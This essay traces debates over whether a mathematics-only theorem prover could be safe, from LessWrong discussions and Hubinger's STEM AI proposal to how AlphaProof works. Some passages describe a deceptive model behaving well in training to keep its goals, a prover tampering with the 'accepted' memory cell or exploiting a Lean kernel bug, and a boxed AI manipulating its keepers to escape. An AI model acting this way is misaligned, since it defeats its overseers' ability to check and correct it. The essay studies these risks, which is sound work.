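One reader replied that this was two plans, one for making a lot of money and one for saving the world with it. The reader said that plenty of clever people were already working on the first, and thought that persuading a billionaire or a government to pay was more likely to work than earning the money. Azsantosk agreed, and added that the persuading could start at once, without waiting for a mathematical AI. Another reader warned that an oracle worth $100 billion would attract thieves. Azsantosk proposed keeping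 it in a shielded room without an internet connection, and thought only a state could then steal it.

The first reader's point is hard to answer. The prover supplies money and some break-ins, but the step that would reduce the danger is a diplomatic agreement, which doesn't follow from any theorem. Making money with proofs also requires information the prover doesn't have. A proof can show that a trading rule would have made money on past prices, but not that it will make money next year.

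### Could alignment be a theorem?

A more direct use would be to have the prover solve the alignment problem itself. In March 2022, a reader asked about inner alignment in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a discussion thread about the debates in which Yudkowsky, his MIRI colleague Nate Soares and others took questions. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective it was trained on, when training may have produced an optimiser with a different objective. This looked to the reader like a question about mathematical functions, which a prover could answer without knowing anything about people or the universe.

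The reader sketched the theorem as

∃ f : (A → R) → A such that P(f)

Here A is the set of possible actions and R is the set of real numbers. A function from A to R gives every action a score. f takes a scoring function and returns an action, so f is an optimiser. P is the safety property, for example that f never creates other optimisers that make it fail at its own objective. A constructive proof would supply both f and the evidence that f has this property, just as a constructive proof that 6 is even supplies the number 3.

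Soares responded by asking what property P should be. P could require that f, given a true description of what each action leads to, picks the best action. Argmax does this, but knowing that doesn't help, because argmax may have to compare every possible action, and just 100 yes-or-no choices can be combined in about 10³⁰ ways. P could instead require that f picks a fairly good action using a limited amount of computing. Soares expected that finding such a function would take longer than it would take somebody else to end the world with AI. But he set that objection aside, because he thought the plan would fail even if the prover succeeded.

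The theorem guarantees a good action only if f is given a correct description of which actions are good, and producing that description is much of the hard work. Nobody yet knows the exact laws of physics, and even if somebody did, an optimiser would need a coarser description of the world than one in quantum fields. Predicting an action's consequences is hard at any level of description, and so is judging whether they are good. Anyone who could do all this would already have solved alignment and a good part of how to build a capable AI, and would have little need for the theorem.

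Soares accepted that a pivotal act might depend on some simple mathematical question, but he had never heard of anyone proposing one. If the approach were on course to work in 15 years, he said, people would already be explaining why one particular conjecture was the only obstacle and working out how to state it formally.

Yudkowsky agreed that the main obstacle was stating the theorem. He thought the proof search might be somewhat dangerous too, but that this hardly mattered without a theorem to prove. He asked how anyone would state a theorem that an AI would put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate, inventing whatever technology that took, without destroying the world. Anyone who could state it, he said, would have done "250% of the work required to align an AGI" (an AI with general abilities at or above human level).

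The reader replied that the hoped-for theorem would only ensure that an AI told to produce strawberries really did try to produce them. The AI would probably still destroy the world in the process. No one could ensure even that much in 2022, because developers could not reliably give a trained system any chosen goal. This narrower theorem needs no account of what is good, so it avoids part of Soares's objection. But it still needs a precise definition of an optimiser, and the reader admitted to not knowing what optimisation really is.

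Logan Zoellner ran into the same obstacle in February 2023 with *A list of things I might do with a proof oracle*, which gave 20 uses related to alignment. His oracle could prove theorems and also translate a problem stated as rigorously as a mathematics olympiad question into a formal statement. The list ranged from an encryption scheme that would resist quantum computers to proving or disproving the existence of God. It defined an AI as aligned if a simulation of all living humans, given unlimited time to study the world the AI had created, would approve of it. Commenters replied that most of the entries had no formal statement, and that for some, finding one would be the hard part.

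Zoellner said he had only wanted to refute the claim that provers would not help at all, and estimated that two or three of the 20 entries were practical with near-future AI systems. One commenter saw promise only in a chatbot that was provably "helpful, harmless and honest", and added that somebody would first have to define those words formally. Zoellner would have guessed that the Collatz conjecture was the easiest entry to formalise. It is already a precise statement, but its only link to alignment was the hope that a proof would bring useful new mathematics.

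### Benefits short of a pivotal act

The objection that a safe prover is useless assumes that only a pivotal act counts. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues against this. If humanity has to change course to be safe, many people and institutions could bring that about through separate acts. This takes more coordination than a single act, but it may be more practical and involve less extreme risk-taking. On this view, making one contribution among many is a good reason to build something, provided the benefit outweighs the risk of building it.

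Whether a safe theorem prover would be useful depends mainly on how much time there is. Yudkowsky expected that soon after someone built the first AI capable of destroying the world, several groups would have one, and somebody would use it. The modest benefits of a theorem prover would then have no time to add up. Someone who expects a slower and more manageable danger has much more reason to want those benefits.

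Verified software is the clearest example, because here people often do know the theorem they want. An engineer who has written a program for compressing files wants every file to come back unchanged. In Lean, that is one line:

```lean
theorem roundtrip (x : List UInt8) : decompress (compress x) = x
```

The statement covers every possible list of bytes, not just the files that somebody tests. The engineer doesn't need to read the proof, so even Alice's final box, with its single bit, would be useful. If people wrote both the program and the statement, the AI has no design to hide anything in. But the statement leaves out a lot. For example, a `compress` function that returned the file unchanged would satisfy it without saving any space. Levine lists the same kind of failure, in which a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities gives a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician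 meant.

Verified software could make computers harder for a dangerous AI to break into, and it could strengthen the proof checkers that the proposal depends on. It would not stop a reckless company from building such an AI.

A safe theorem prover might also help with mathematics about AI itself, and Levine lists eight open problems related to this. The first is to determine how long a proof FairBot has to look for. The original FairBot may search forever, so Andrew Critch published a version in 2019 that considers only proofs up to a set length. In July 2026, while checking the text of this problem, the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and other researchers have proved a version of the theorem in Lean. As of September, it was still not known how large the limit must be for two FairBots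 to cooperate.

In other ways the eight problems support Bob. Only one consists entirely of a statement to prove or refute. It concerns small networks that add numbers as on a clock face, and whether their simplest exact solutions (in a precise geometric sense) must all use a method that people can read from the network. Six require finding an unknown formula, threshold or probability, so a prover could settle them only after somebody had guessed the answer. For the remaining one, researchers must first find the right definition.

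General-purpose models now do some of that work too. Levine reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of open problems in one night in July 2026, and that Sol then checked whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. This is the wide channel that Bob warned Alice about. Sol's checks catch bad problems but would not necessarily catch a clever proposal from a hostile system.

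One of the eight comes close to what the reader asked Soares and Yudkowsky for in 2022. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to move right, and kept moving right when the researchers moved the coin. Levine reduces the game to one dimension and varies how often the coin lies elsewhere in training. The problem is to find the probability that a small trained network will move right when it should go to the coin. Mathematicians know the answer for linear policies, the simplest kind, but not for networks with as few as two hidden units. This is a precise question about whether a trained system has learned the intended goal. It doesn't require the description that Soares thought so hard to write, because the setting contains only a line and a coin. A prover could work on it once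 somebody proposed a formula.

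## Whether mathematics can be learned without a model of the world, 2019 to 2022

Alice wanted an Oracle that knew nothing about human beings, but she never said where its abilities would come from. Machine learning made this a practical question, because a trained system gets its abilities from examples or practice. Builders who want it to know nothing about people have to keep information about people out of its training. Between 2019 and 2022, writers on AI risk argued over whether this would make a system safer, and whether one that learned only mathematics would pick up dangerous skills anyway.

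### A system that does not model people

Because human values are hard to write down, most safety methods of the time trained AI systems to predict what people would approve of. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI called for more work on AI that does without such predictions. They used "human model" to mean a model of how people judge or behave, such as a network that predicts whether a person would say yes or no to a described outcome.

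Their first argument is about checking an AI's work. Suppose an AI is to design a transit system for a new city, and planners first test the AI on imaginary cities. Its designs look good and come with sensible arguments. If the AI knows nothing about people, it can't have aimed at what planners like, so the designs probably are good. If it does model people, some designs may look good only because the AI has learned what gets approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this with a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, and whose high mark mostly reflects skill at exams.

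As an invented example of how large the effect could be, suppose an AI produces 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good, and the planners approve every good one. If they also mistakenly approve a tenth of the bad ones, they approve 190 designs, of which 53% are good. If the AI can make nine in ten of the bad designs look good, they approve 910, of which 11% are good.

Their other main argument is that keeping an AI ignorant of people limits the damage from ordinary bugs. If a coding mistake reversed the sign of the AI's objective, the result would be less harmful if the objective concerned abstract puzzles rather than human preferences. A system with a good psychological model of its operators could also hide its activities from them or manipulate them much more easily.

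The checking argument matters less for an AI that writes formal proofs than for a transit planner, because Lean's kernel checks the proofs and flattery can't affect the result. It still matters wherever a person has to judge something, such as whether a proposed definition captures the intended idea. But keeping an AI ignorant of people doesn't protect the kernel, because exploiting a bug like the July 2026 one takes knowledge of Lean, not psychology, and a prover that trains against Lean gets constant practice with it.

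Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged the drawbacks of such a system, using theorem proving as one example. Like Bob, they saw no obvious way to use even a superintelligent prover to bring about a good future. People would have to turn their vague aims into exact tasks without help from a system that understands what they mean. Human thinking may also be worth copying, in which case a system that avoids it will be worse at its job.

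Mathematics avoids part of this problem because a formal statement is already an exact task. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that some existing safety methods might work without human models if an independent algorithm replaced the human judge. Mathematics has such an algorithm, the proof checker. The advantage shrinks if people also grade the reasoning behind each proof to make sure the system thinks as they intended, because the system then learns about the graders from their grades.

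### STEM AI and its four tests

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described a design of this kind called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A mathematics-only system would be its narrowest version. Builders would train a model only on abstract technical problems and use transparency tools, which examine what happens inside a network, to check that the model's computation never concerns anything outside such problems.

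Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, applied four tests to each proposal. One of them, outer alignment, is whether people would like the result if a model actually pursued the objective that training rewards. He thought STEM AI probably fails this test because, in the limit, the best solver of technical problems would have instrumental goals that put it in conflict with people, as in the Riemann story. He hoped that builders could prevent this in practice, and that this would be easier if the model had no knowledge of people.

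Inner alignment, which a reader later raised with Soares, is the problem that a learned optimiser (Hubinger's term is mesa-optimizer) may pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on. Training searches for network weights that raise the average reward R on the training problems. One kind of network that scores well also searches, picking at each point the action with the highest value on an internal score U. Training favours any U that leads to high reward on those problems, whether or not U is the same as R.

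In a prover, U might measure whether the proof is valid, whether the remaining goals are getting shorter, or whether a certain memory cell ends up holding the value for "accepted". All three might lead to the same proofs throughout training. But if U measures the memory cell, the prover has an incentive to tamper with the machine if it ever gets the chance.

In the September 2021 dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky took evolution as a sign that hard optimisation for one thing produces a desire for other things that went along with it. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people don't explicitly try to pass on as many genes as possible. Ngo answered that our ancestors couldn't understand the concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them aim for it. A prover probably does have some concept of a valid proof, so training has a better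 chance of making it aim for valid proofs.

The worst case is a deceptive model, which has some other objective and behaves well in training so that its builders won't change that objective. Hubinger doubted that transparency tools could reliably catch a model that was actively trying to fool them. But a model can follow this strategy only if it knows that it is in training and that somebody might change it, and the sandbox is meant to keep it from learning this.

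Hubinger pointed out that a model that considers only things inside the sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it. Suppose a mathematics-only system has to find the fastest program for some family of search problems, and the best answer is a general learning program. The first system has never modeled the world, but the program it wrote will learn about the world as soon as somebody runs it on data from outside mathematics. Players of *The Friendly AI Game* had raised much the same worry about helpers in 2011.

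He suggested that builders either try to prevent all learned optimisation or allow only "myopic" optimisers, which choose an output by some fixed standard and not by its consequences. A myopic prover would not answer badly now to get easier problems later. Preventing all learned optimisation fits mathematics poorly, because finding a proof is a search, and a network that plans several lemmas ahead is already optimising. Builders could put the search into hand-written code and use the network only to guess which step to try next.

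The other two tests concern whether anyone would use the system. Training competitiveness means that a team with a reasonable lead could use the training method without losing that lead. For STEM AI, Hubinger thought this depended on how hard technical problems are for machine learning compared with language. There had already been progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but he left open how far it would go. If training on text written by people were the most efficient way to produce mathematical skill, a team that refused to use it would fall behind.

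An AI system is performance-competitive if it can do what people want advanced AI for. Hubinger called performance competitiveness one of the proposal's biggest sticking points, but he thought that protein folding or nanotechnology alone could bring enormous economic benefits, cure major illnesses, and perhaps give the owners enough of an advantage to pay for making other kinds of AI safe. These examples all concern the physical world, so a system confined to mathematics loses most of these benefits.

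He also thought STEM AI was the only one of the 11 proposals that could not help align later AI systems. Its safety comes from not modeling people, so it cannot work out how to make an AI do what people want. It could even make things worse if its inventions made powerful AI easier to build but no easier to align.

This claim is slightly too strong for mathematics. The problem of how long a proof two FairBots need bears on safety and doesn't mention people. But Soares objected to alignment by theorem because somebody has to describe which outcomes are good, and a system that knows nothing about people can't help with that.

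### Handaxes and theorems

STEM AI assumes that a model trained on mathematics learns mathematics and not much else. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about this at length. Ngo imagined an AI that practises on theorems, perhaps with a second AI setting problems meant to defeat it. He expected it could become far better than people at proving theorems without goals about the real world.

Ngo thought people seek power largely because of how they evolved. They had to survive in a harsh environment, their groups rewarded power, and their genes carried so little knowledge that each person had to learn about the world from scratch. An AI that trains on mathematics goes through none of this. Evolution also did very little to adapt human brains to science, so he thought it should be significantly easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world.

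Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was imagining these abilities as more separate than they are. He said that if Ngo knew how people reuse their reasoning about "chipped handaxes and other humans" to prove theorems, Ngo would find it more plausible that skill at proving theorems would extend to making handaxes and manipulating people. Yudkowsky compared this with training a system to drive only red cars, which would leave it very close to being able to drive blue cars because the same patterns work for both.

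The comparison works better for planning than for knowledge. A car's colour makes no difference to driving it, but manipulating people requires facts about them that no proof contains. A powerful prover might therefore have much of the planning ability needed for manipulation but none of the facts. Lacking them offers some protection, but if Yudkowsky is right about the planning ability, the prover would learn quickly once it had access to those facts.

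Ngo pointed to GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that could do some reasoning without being much of an agent. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 relied on huge numbers of memorised, shallow patterns, and he suspected that enlarging such models would not produce true general intelligence. He also recalled an old debate with Robin Hanson, who had thought that AI would need training in many separate domains. GPT-3 generalised even more than Yudkowsky had argued. Ngo's written summary in Ngo and Yudkowsky's *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts with contrary evidence, that AI had solved chess and other "grand challenges" with far less generality than people expected to need.

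Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, questioned in a comment on the dialogue how much can be concluded from the human case. Evolution could not have selected our ancestors for proving theorems, so any evolved creature that proves them has to use faculties it acquired for other reasons. People would be reusing their reasoning about tools and each other even if there were many other ways to do mathematics. The human case is therefore about equally likely whether Yudkowsky's theory is true or false, so it can't support the theory much. Turner still counted it as some evidence for Yudkowsky, because at least one kind of mind that proves theorems also reasons about people.

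The human case also shows transfer only from dealing with tools and tribes to mathematics, while Yudkowsky's argument depends on transfer in the opposite direction. A faculty that evolved to cope with many different tasks could well cover mathematics too, but one that developed on mathematics alone might cover little else. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, since he said that even making handaxes is connected by default to taking over the world if a system learns it "in a very general way". Experiments can measure how general a method training produces, but nobody in this exchange had such measurements.

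Turner also thought that what an AI reasons about matters. Yudkowsky had said that every AI output has effects in the world, whatever its programmers call the task. Turner replied that this is also true of a program that plays Pac-Man, yet the best possible Pac-Man player is harmless. Turner thought the question was when an AI's reasoning enters a domain where the best plan endangers people.

Yudkowsky found it plausible that a machine could be superhuman at formal proof without being an agent, though he allowed that reality might turn out otherwise. On this point he was closer to Ngo than the remark about handaxes suggests. He said that "human math is very much about goals", because people pursue smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, but he thought a machine could divide the work differently. A neural network could supply the intuition, and an outer search like the one in DeepMind's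 game-playing program AlphaZero could direct it. That search might be powerful enough without reflecting on itself.

He also thought an AI with the general ability of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He worried more about one at Einstein's level. Ngo had in mind a machine that understands mathematics more deeply than people do, and they disagreed mostly about that kind of machine.

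### What proving, conjecturing and explaining require

Part of the difficulty is that "doing mathematics" covers several jobs, which need different amounts of knowledge and planning.

| Job | Knowledge of the physical world | Knowledge of its own situation | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a given statement | Not needed, though it may suggest ideas | At most, how much search remains | Yes, within the proof |
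| Choosing definitions and conjectures | Needed to judge which ones are useful outside mathematics | More, if it manages its own research for months | Yes, over long periods |
| Explaining results to people | Needed for familiar examples | Needed to know who is reading and why | Yes, aimed at changing what a person thinks |

In principle, proving a statement takes no knowledge beyond the axioms and the rules. The ordinary program described earlier, which tries candidate proofs in a fixed order, would eventually find any proof that exists with unlimited computing power. But an alphabet of 64 characters gives about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ strings of length 100, so a practical prover needs good guesses about where to look. People get some of their guesses from physical intuition, for example by picturing a surface or a flowing liquid. The slow program shows that such intuition is never logically necessary,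 but it doesn't show that a machine can guess as well without it.

A prover with a time limit also benefits from tracking how many steps it has left. It can treat this as just another number, without representing the computer or budget behind it. Yudkowsky distinguished whether an AI needs a model of itself from whether it might develop one by accident. He thought this could easily happen somewhere among a network's unreadable numbers, especially if the model helped even slightly. Ngo thought it very unlikely unless training pushed hard in that direction. Training to prove single statements seems to provide little push, since facts about the machine rarely help prove a lemma.

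Choosing what to prove is harder. There are infinitely many true statements, starting with 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, and nearly all are worthless. A system that selects short statements with many consequences might find rich mathematics. But people care about many equations because of what they describe, and a system without knowledge of physics can't identify those equations.

Conjecturing resembles science. Someone who works out 1, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and guesses that the sums are always squares, is inferring a hidden rule from observations. Yudkowsky suggested that inferring hidden causes may be inseparable from mathematics, and that this would be no reason to consider science safer. It would mean that a system might learn to reason scientifically from mathematics. But Yudkowsky also listed forming hypotheses about the real world and planning experiments as reasons why science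 is riskier than proving theorems. A mathematician's experiments are calculations, which an AI can do without acting on the outside world.

Developing a theory can also take months or years, and Ngo hoped that AI would find long tasks hard. He compared mathematics with running a company, which depends much more on long-term memory, motivation and coherence. He imagined an AI that reasons brilliantly about experiments for a few days but forgets what it is doing after a week or a month, because it never trained on longer tasks. Yudkowsky replied that the language model Transformer-XL, as he remembered it, had trained with an attention window of about 380 tokens (fragments of text) and then coped with about 4,000. This tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo, though a hundredfold one would have surprised him a little. Builders who rely on a short attention span for safety give up any theory that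 takes longer than that to develop.

Explaining results undoes most of the protection that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. A good explanation depends on what its readers already know, where they will get confused and what will convince them. A system that can predict this has a psychological model of its readers. Ngo guessed that the need for people to understand and judge the solutions was one reason Yudkowsky considered science so much thornier than theorem proving, and Yudkowsky confirmed this. Builders could have a second AI write the explanations, but it would need to understand both the proofs and the readers, and it would bring back the risk they had kept out of the first AI.

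### What mathematical text reveals about its authors

Even a system that only proves theorems may learn about people from the mathematics in its training data. The earlier Lean examples contain English words such as "even" and "compress". The type `UInt8` in the compression theorem means a whole number stored in eight bits, which is a clue about the authors' computers. The use of base ten is another clue, since it is no more natural for numbers than base twelve, and probability textbooks are full of dice and cards. Kumar and Garrabrant warned that even highly abstract puzzles carry information about whoever designed them, especially if the puzzles are meant to represent human problems.

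Yudkowsky had argued in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that a superintelligence could do a great deal with such clues. In the story, one star per second suddenly becomes brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256, and people on Earth record the changes as a string of bits. The string roughly repeats every 32 bits and again every 16,384, which suggests a grid of 32-bit cells in rows of 512. The string stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half. Over many years, scientists work out that the grid shows objects in five-dimensional space. More grids follow at ten-year intervals, and the scientists use them to infer the laws of physics there.

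The senders are slow and rather dim aliens whose computers are simulating our universe. People study the aliens' psychology, pretend to be stupid, and persuade the aliens to give them access to the alien version of the internet. They then trick one of the aliens into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes humanity half a billion years, but only three days pass for the aliens. The humans stand for an AI in a box, and the aliens for its keepers.

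Defenders of mathematics-only training reply that no AI could deduce the physical world from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. *That Alien Message* itself contains a reason to agree with them. It accepts that a bit tells an observer nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For two possible worlds A and B,

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(data if A) / P(data if B)

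Flickering stars are strong evidence about which world an observer is in, because they are much more likely in some worlds than in others. But 2 + 2 = 4 follows from the axioms in every world, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't change the odds, however clever the observer is.

This only stops the system from learning about the world through the truth of a theorem. Which theorems somebody included and how they wrote them down can still be evidence. Suppose authors with ten fingers use base ten 90% of the time and other authors use it 10% of the time. If the odds that an author has ten fingers start out even, one page of numbers in base ten raises them to nine to one. Builders could replace every name with a meaningless code and delete the comments, but the choice of theorems would remain. A system that makes up its own mathematics from the axioms would see far less, but it would still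 see which axioms somebody chose, and perhaps that its searches always end after a certain number of steps.

The humans in the story also have advantages that such a system would lack. They know about pictures, evolution and deceit before the message arrives because they live in a physical world, and the aliens later try to teach them words. A system that has seen only axioms would have to invent the idea of an outside world before it could look for evidence of one. *That Alien Message* avoids this problem by appealing to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of reasoning that considers every computable universe from the start and gives more weight to simpler ones. But the method needs infinite computing power, and a real network develops mainly the ideas that increase its reward in training.

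A network's training method matters as well as its training data. If it learns by predicting the next line of proofs that people wrote, anything it learns about how those people think helps it predict. If it learns only from a checker that accepts or rejects its attempts, that knowledge is much less useful. Even then, if people set the problems, it would help to know that they like problems with neat solutions.

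## How AlphaProof and other Lean-based provers work

While writers on AI risk argued over what a mathematical AI would learn, other researchers were building provers that learned from human proofs and used a checker to test every attempt. The best known, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, worked with a geometry program to come within a point of a gold medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school pupils. Among strong provers, it is the closest match to the old proposal.

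### Earlier neural provers

AlphaProof's design goes back to GPT-f, which Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever presented in 2020. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people usually write a proof as a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the proof state, which lists the goals still to prove and the assumptions available for each. GPT-f uses a language model to suggest the next tactic from the current state.

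A search program then selects which suggestions to follow, as *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes. The program keeps a tree of all the states it has reached and picks the unexplored state with the highest score. It uses the model to generate several possible next steps from that state and passes them to the proof assistant, which returns either new states or error messages. The program repeats this until it finds a proof or reaches its computing limit.

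The score is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the steps leading to a state. The program adds logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same ranking. Suppose the model gives every step of a good proof a probability of one half. After ten steps the score is about 0.001, so the program will go back and try an opening step with a probability of 1% before it takes the eleventh step. The score includes no estimate of how close a state is to a finished proof.

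*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) added an estimate of whether a goal is provable. It also handled tactics that split a goal into several new ones, all of which the program must prove for that tactic to prove the original goal. The program selects a promising partial proof, tries new tactics on its unfinished goals, and passes the resulting estimates back towards the original theorem, so a dead end deep in the search lowers the score of the opening step that led to it.

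### What AlphaProof learned from

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the DeepMind algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero could start from the rules alone because even random play sometimes wins a game of chess. Random tactics, however, almost never complete an interesting proof, so a prover that started from nothing would have very little to learn from.

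DeepMind therefore first trained AlphaProof's language model on code and mathematical text, which contain the notation and many common patterns of argument. It then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a more specific set of examples, in this case proofs that people had written in Lean. After that, the model could make sensible guesses at the next tactic, and practice could begin.

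AlphaProof needed problems to practise on, and people had written few in Lean. DeepMind produced more by autoformalisation, the machine translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language. Thomas Hubert, one of AlphaProof's lead developers, explained in a briefing that the team fine-tuned Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to translate about a million problem statements from English into Lean (Axios, *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz*, 2024). A Nature Asia press release (2025) on the later scientific paper gives the number of formal statements as 80 million. If they all came from the same million problems, that is about 80 formal versions of each.

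Many of those versions could be wrong without spoiling the training, because a mistranslated problem is still a legitimate exercise. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement a − b + b = a is true for integers, but it becomes false if Gemini makes a and b natural numbers, because 3 − 5 + 5 is then 5. AlphaProof can still train on the false statement, because it tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and Lean checks a disproof just as strictly. A mistranslation does matter when somebody wants the answer to the original question.

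Whenever AlphaProof found a proof that Lean accepted, the training program adjusted the language model to make the successful tactics more likely in similar positions. Because Lean checked the proofs, nobody had to grade them. The improved model could then prove harder problems, and training on those proofs improved it further. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof worked through millions of problems this way in the weeks before the competition.

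### A theorem as a game

In the Harvard lecture *Reinforcement Learning for the Game of Formal Mathematics*, Poesia (2026) treats theorem proving as a game and includes a theorem small enough that a reader can follow the search for its proof. The theorem uses addition on the natural numbers. Two rules define this addition, where succ n means the number after n.

m + 0 = m

m + succ n = succ (m + n)

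The first rule says that n + 0 = n. It is also true that 0 + n = n, but this needs a proof, because neither rule applies until the prover knows whether n is zero. In Lean the statement is:

```lean
theorem zero_add (n : Nat) : add zero n = n := by
```

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game in which the proof state is the board position and a tactic is a move. Its network supplies a policy, which gives each possible tactic a probability, and a value, which estimates how well the proof is going. The numbers that follow are invented.

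Suppose the policy gives `cases n` a probability of 50%, `induction n` 30% and `rfl` 20%. The `rfl` tactic works only if the two sides are equal by definition. Lean rejects it here, so the program drops it. The `cases` tactic treats zero and non-zero numbers separately. The `induction` tactic makes the same split, but in the non-zero case it also lets the prover assume the theorem for the previous number.

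The program has to divide its effort between the tactic that looks best so far and those it has hardly tried. AlphaZero's usual rule, in its simplest form, is to choose the tactic with the highest value of

Q + P × √N / (1 + k)

P is the policy's probability for the tactic, N is how many times the program has chosen any tactic in this position, and k is how many times it has chosen this one. Q is the average value, from 0 to 1, of the results of choosing this tactic, and it starts at 0.

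The program begins with `cases n`, which has the highest probability. For non-zero numbers this leaves a goal with no helpful assumption, and the network values it at only 0.2. After three tries, `cases n` scores 0.2 + 0.5 × √3/4, or about 0.42. The untried `induction n` scores 0.3 × √3, or about 0.52, so the program switches to it and gets two goals:

```lean
⊢ add zero zero = zero

n' : Nat
ih : add zero n' = n'
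⊢ add zero (succ n') = succ n'
```

The symbol `⊢` marks what remains to be proved, and `ih` is the assumption about the previous number. The goal about zero is a case of the first rule, so `rfl` proves it. For the other goal, `rw [add]` applies the second rule and turns the left-hand side into `succ (add zero n')`. Then `rw [ih]` replaces `add zero n'` with `n'`, which makes the two sides match and completes the proof.

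AlphaProof passes back the value of the hardest goal, according to *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a set of notes on a post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of the system's developers. Averaging the values of the two goals would be a mistake, since a position with one trivial goal and one impossible goal is hopeless. Lecture slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai give the reward as −1 for each tactic. On this scoring, the goal about zero is worth −1 and the other −2, so the position after `induction n` is worth −2 and the starting position −3. A shorter proof scores better, at least if it shortens the longest branch.

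### Practising on the target problem

Searching longer helps little if the network never proposes the key step. AlphaProof therefore keeps training while it works on the hardest problems, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. It generates variants of the problem, tries to prove or disprove them, learns from the successes, and returns to the original problem with the updated network.

AlphaProof might first try to prove a statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. Rute (2024) attributes these examples to Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on AI for science and gave them in a podcast. Boulay and colleagues also list generalisations and related lemmas among the variants.

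The 2024 Olympiad's first problem shows how an easier version can help. It asks for every real number α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. Consider the variant in which α has to be a whole number. Rounding then does nothing, and the sum is n × α(n + 1)/2. This is a multiple of n exactly when α(n + 1)/2 is a whole number. Taking n = 2 forces α to be even, and every even α works. The variant takes a few lines and already gives the answer to the full problem, which is the even integers. What remains is to rule out every α that isn't a whole number, and a network that has just learned the easy case has a better chance of finding the rest.

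*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* paper on AlphaProof, refers to millions of variants, while Boulay and colleagues give hundreds of thousands. The figures would be compatible if the smaller one is for a single problem. Either way, the method takes a lot of computation and produces a network specialised in one question.

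### The 2024 Olympiad

The competition has six problems, each worth seven points. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, so the result does not test autoformalisation.

Four of the problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Eric Wieser, who worked on AlphaProof, confirmed in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), a thread on the Lean users' chat site, that the team gave the system such statements with the answer left blank. This makes checking harder, because a program asked which numbers have a certain property could answer "the numbers with that property", and Lean would accept that the two sets are equal. Wieser mentioned tricks that stopped AlphaProof from filling the blank with something that changed the type of the equation.

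The answers came from a general-purpose model, and AlphaProof had to supply the proofs. A reader in Wieser's later thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025) quotes the paper as saying that the team asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could also run Python programs, for hundreds of candidate answers. The correct answer was among them for all four problems.

| Problem | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
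| 1 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof |
| 2 | Number theory | Solved by AlphaProof |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | Solved by AlphaGeometry 2, within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved, although Gemini had guessed the answer |
| 6 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof and by only five human contestants |

The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the four solutions and gave them all full marks. The total was 28 points out of 42, the top of the silver-medal range. AlphaProof earned 21 of the 28 points. Gold started at 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

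The sixth problem is about functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, either f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y). The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take as r varies, and the answer is two. To show that the maximum isn't one, a solver has to find a function that gives two values. One such function is f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, for which the sum is 0 when r = 0 and −2 when r = ½. Nothing in the problem statement suggests this function. Gowers said the program's ability to find a non-obvious construction was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time.

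DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, joked in Wieser's 2024 thread that the students would also have solved more with three days. Gowers also acknowledged the long times but expected them to come down. Scientific American reported his comment on X that the result was far ahead of earlier automatic provers.

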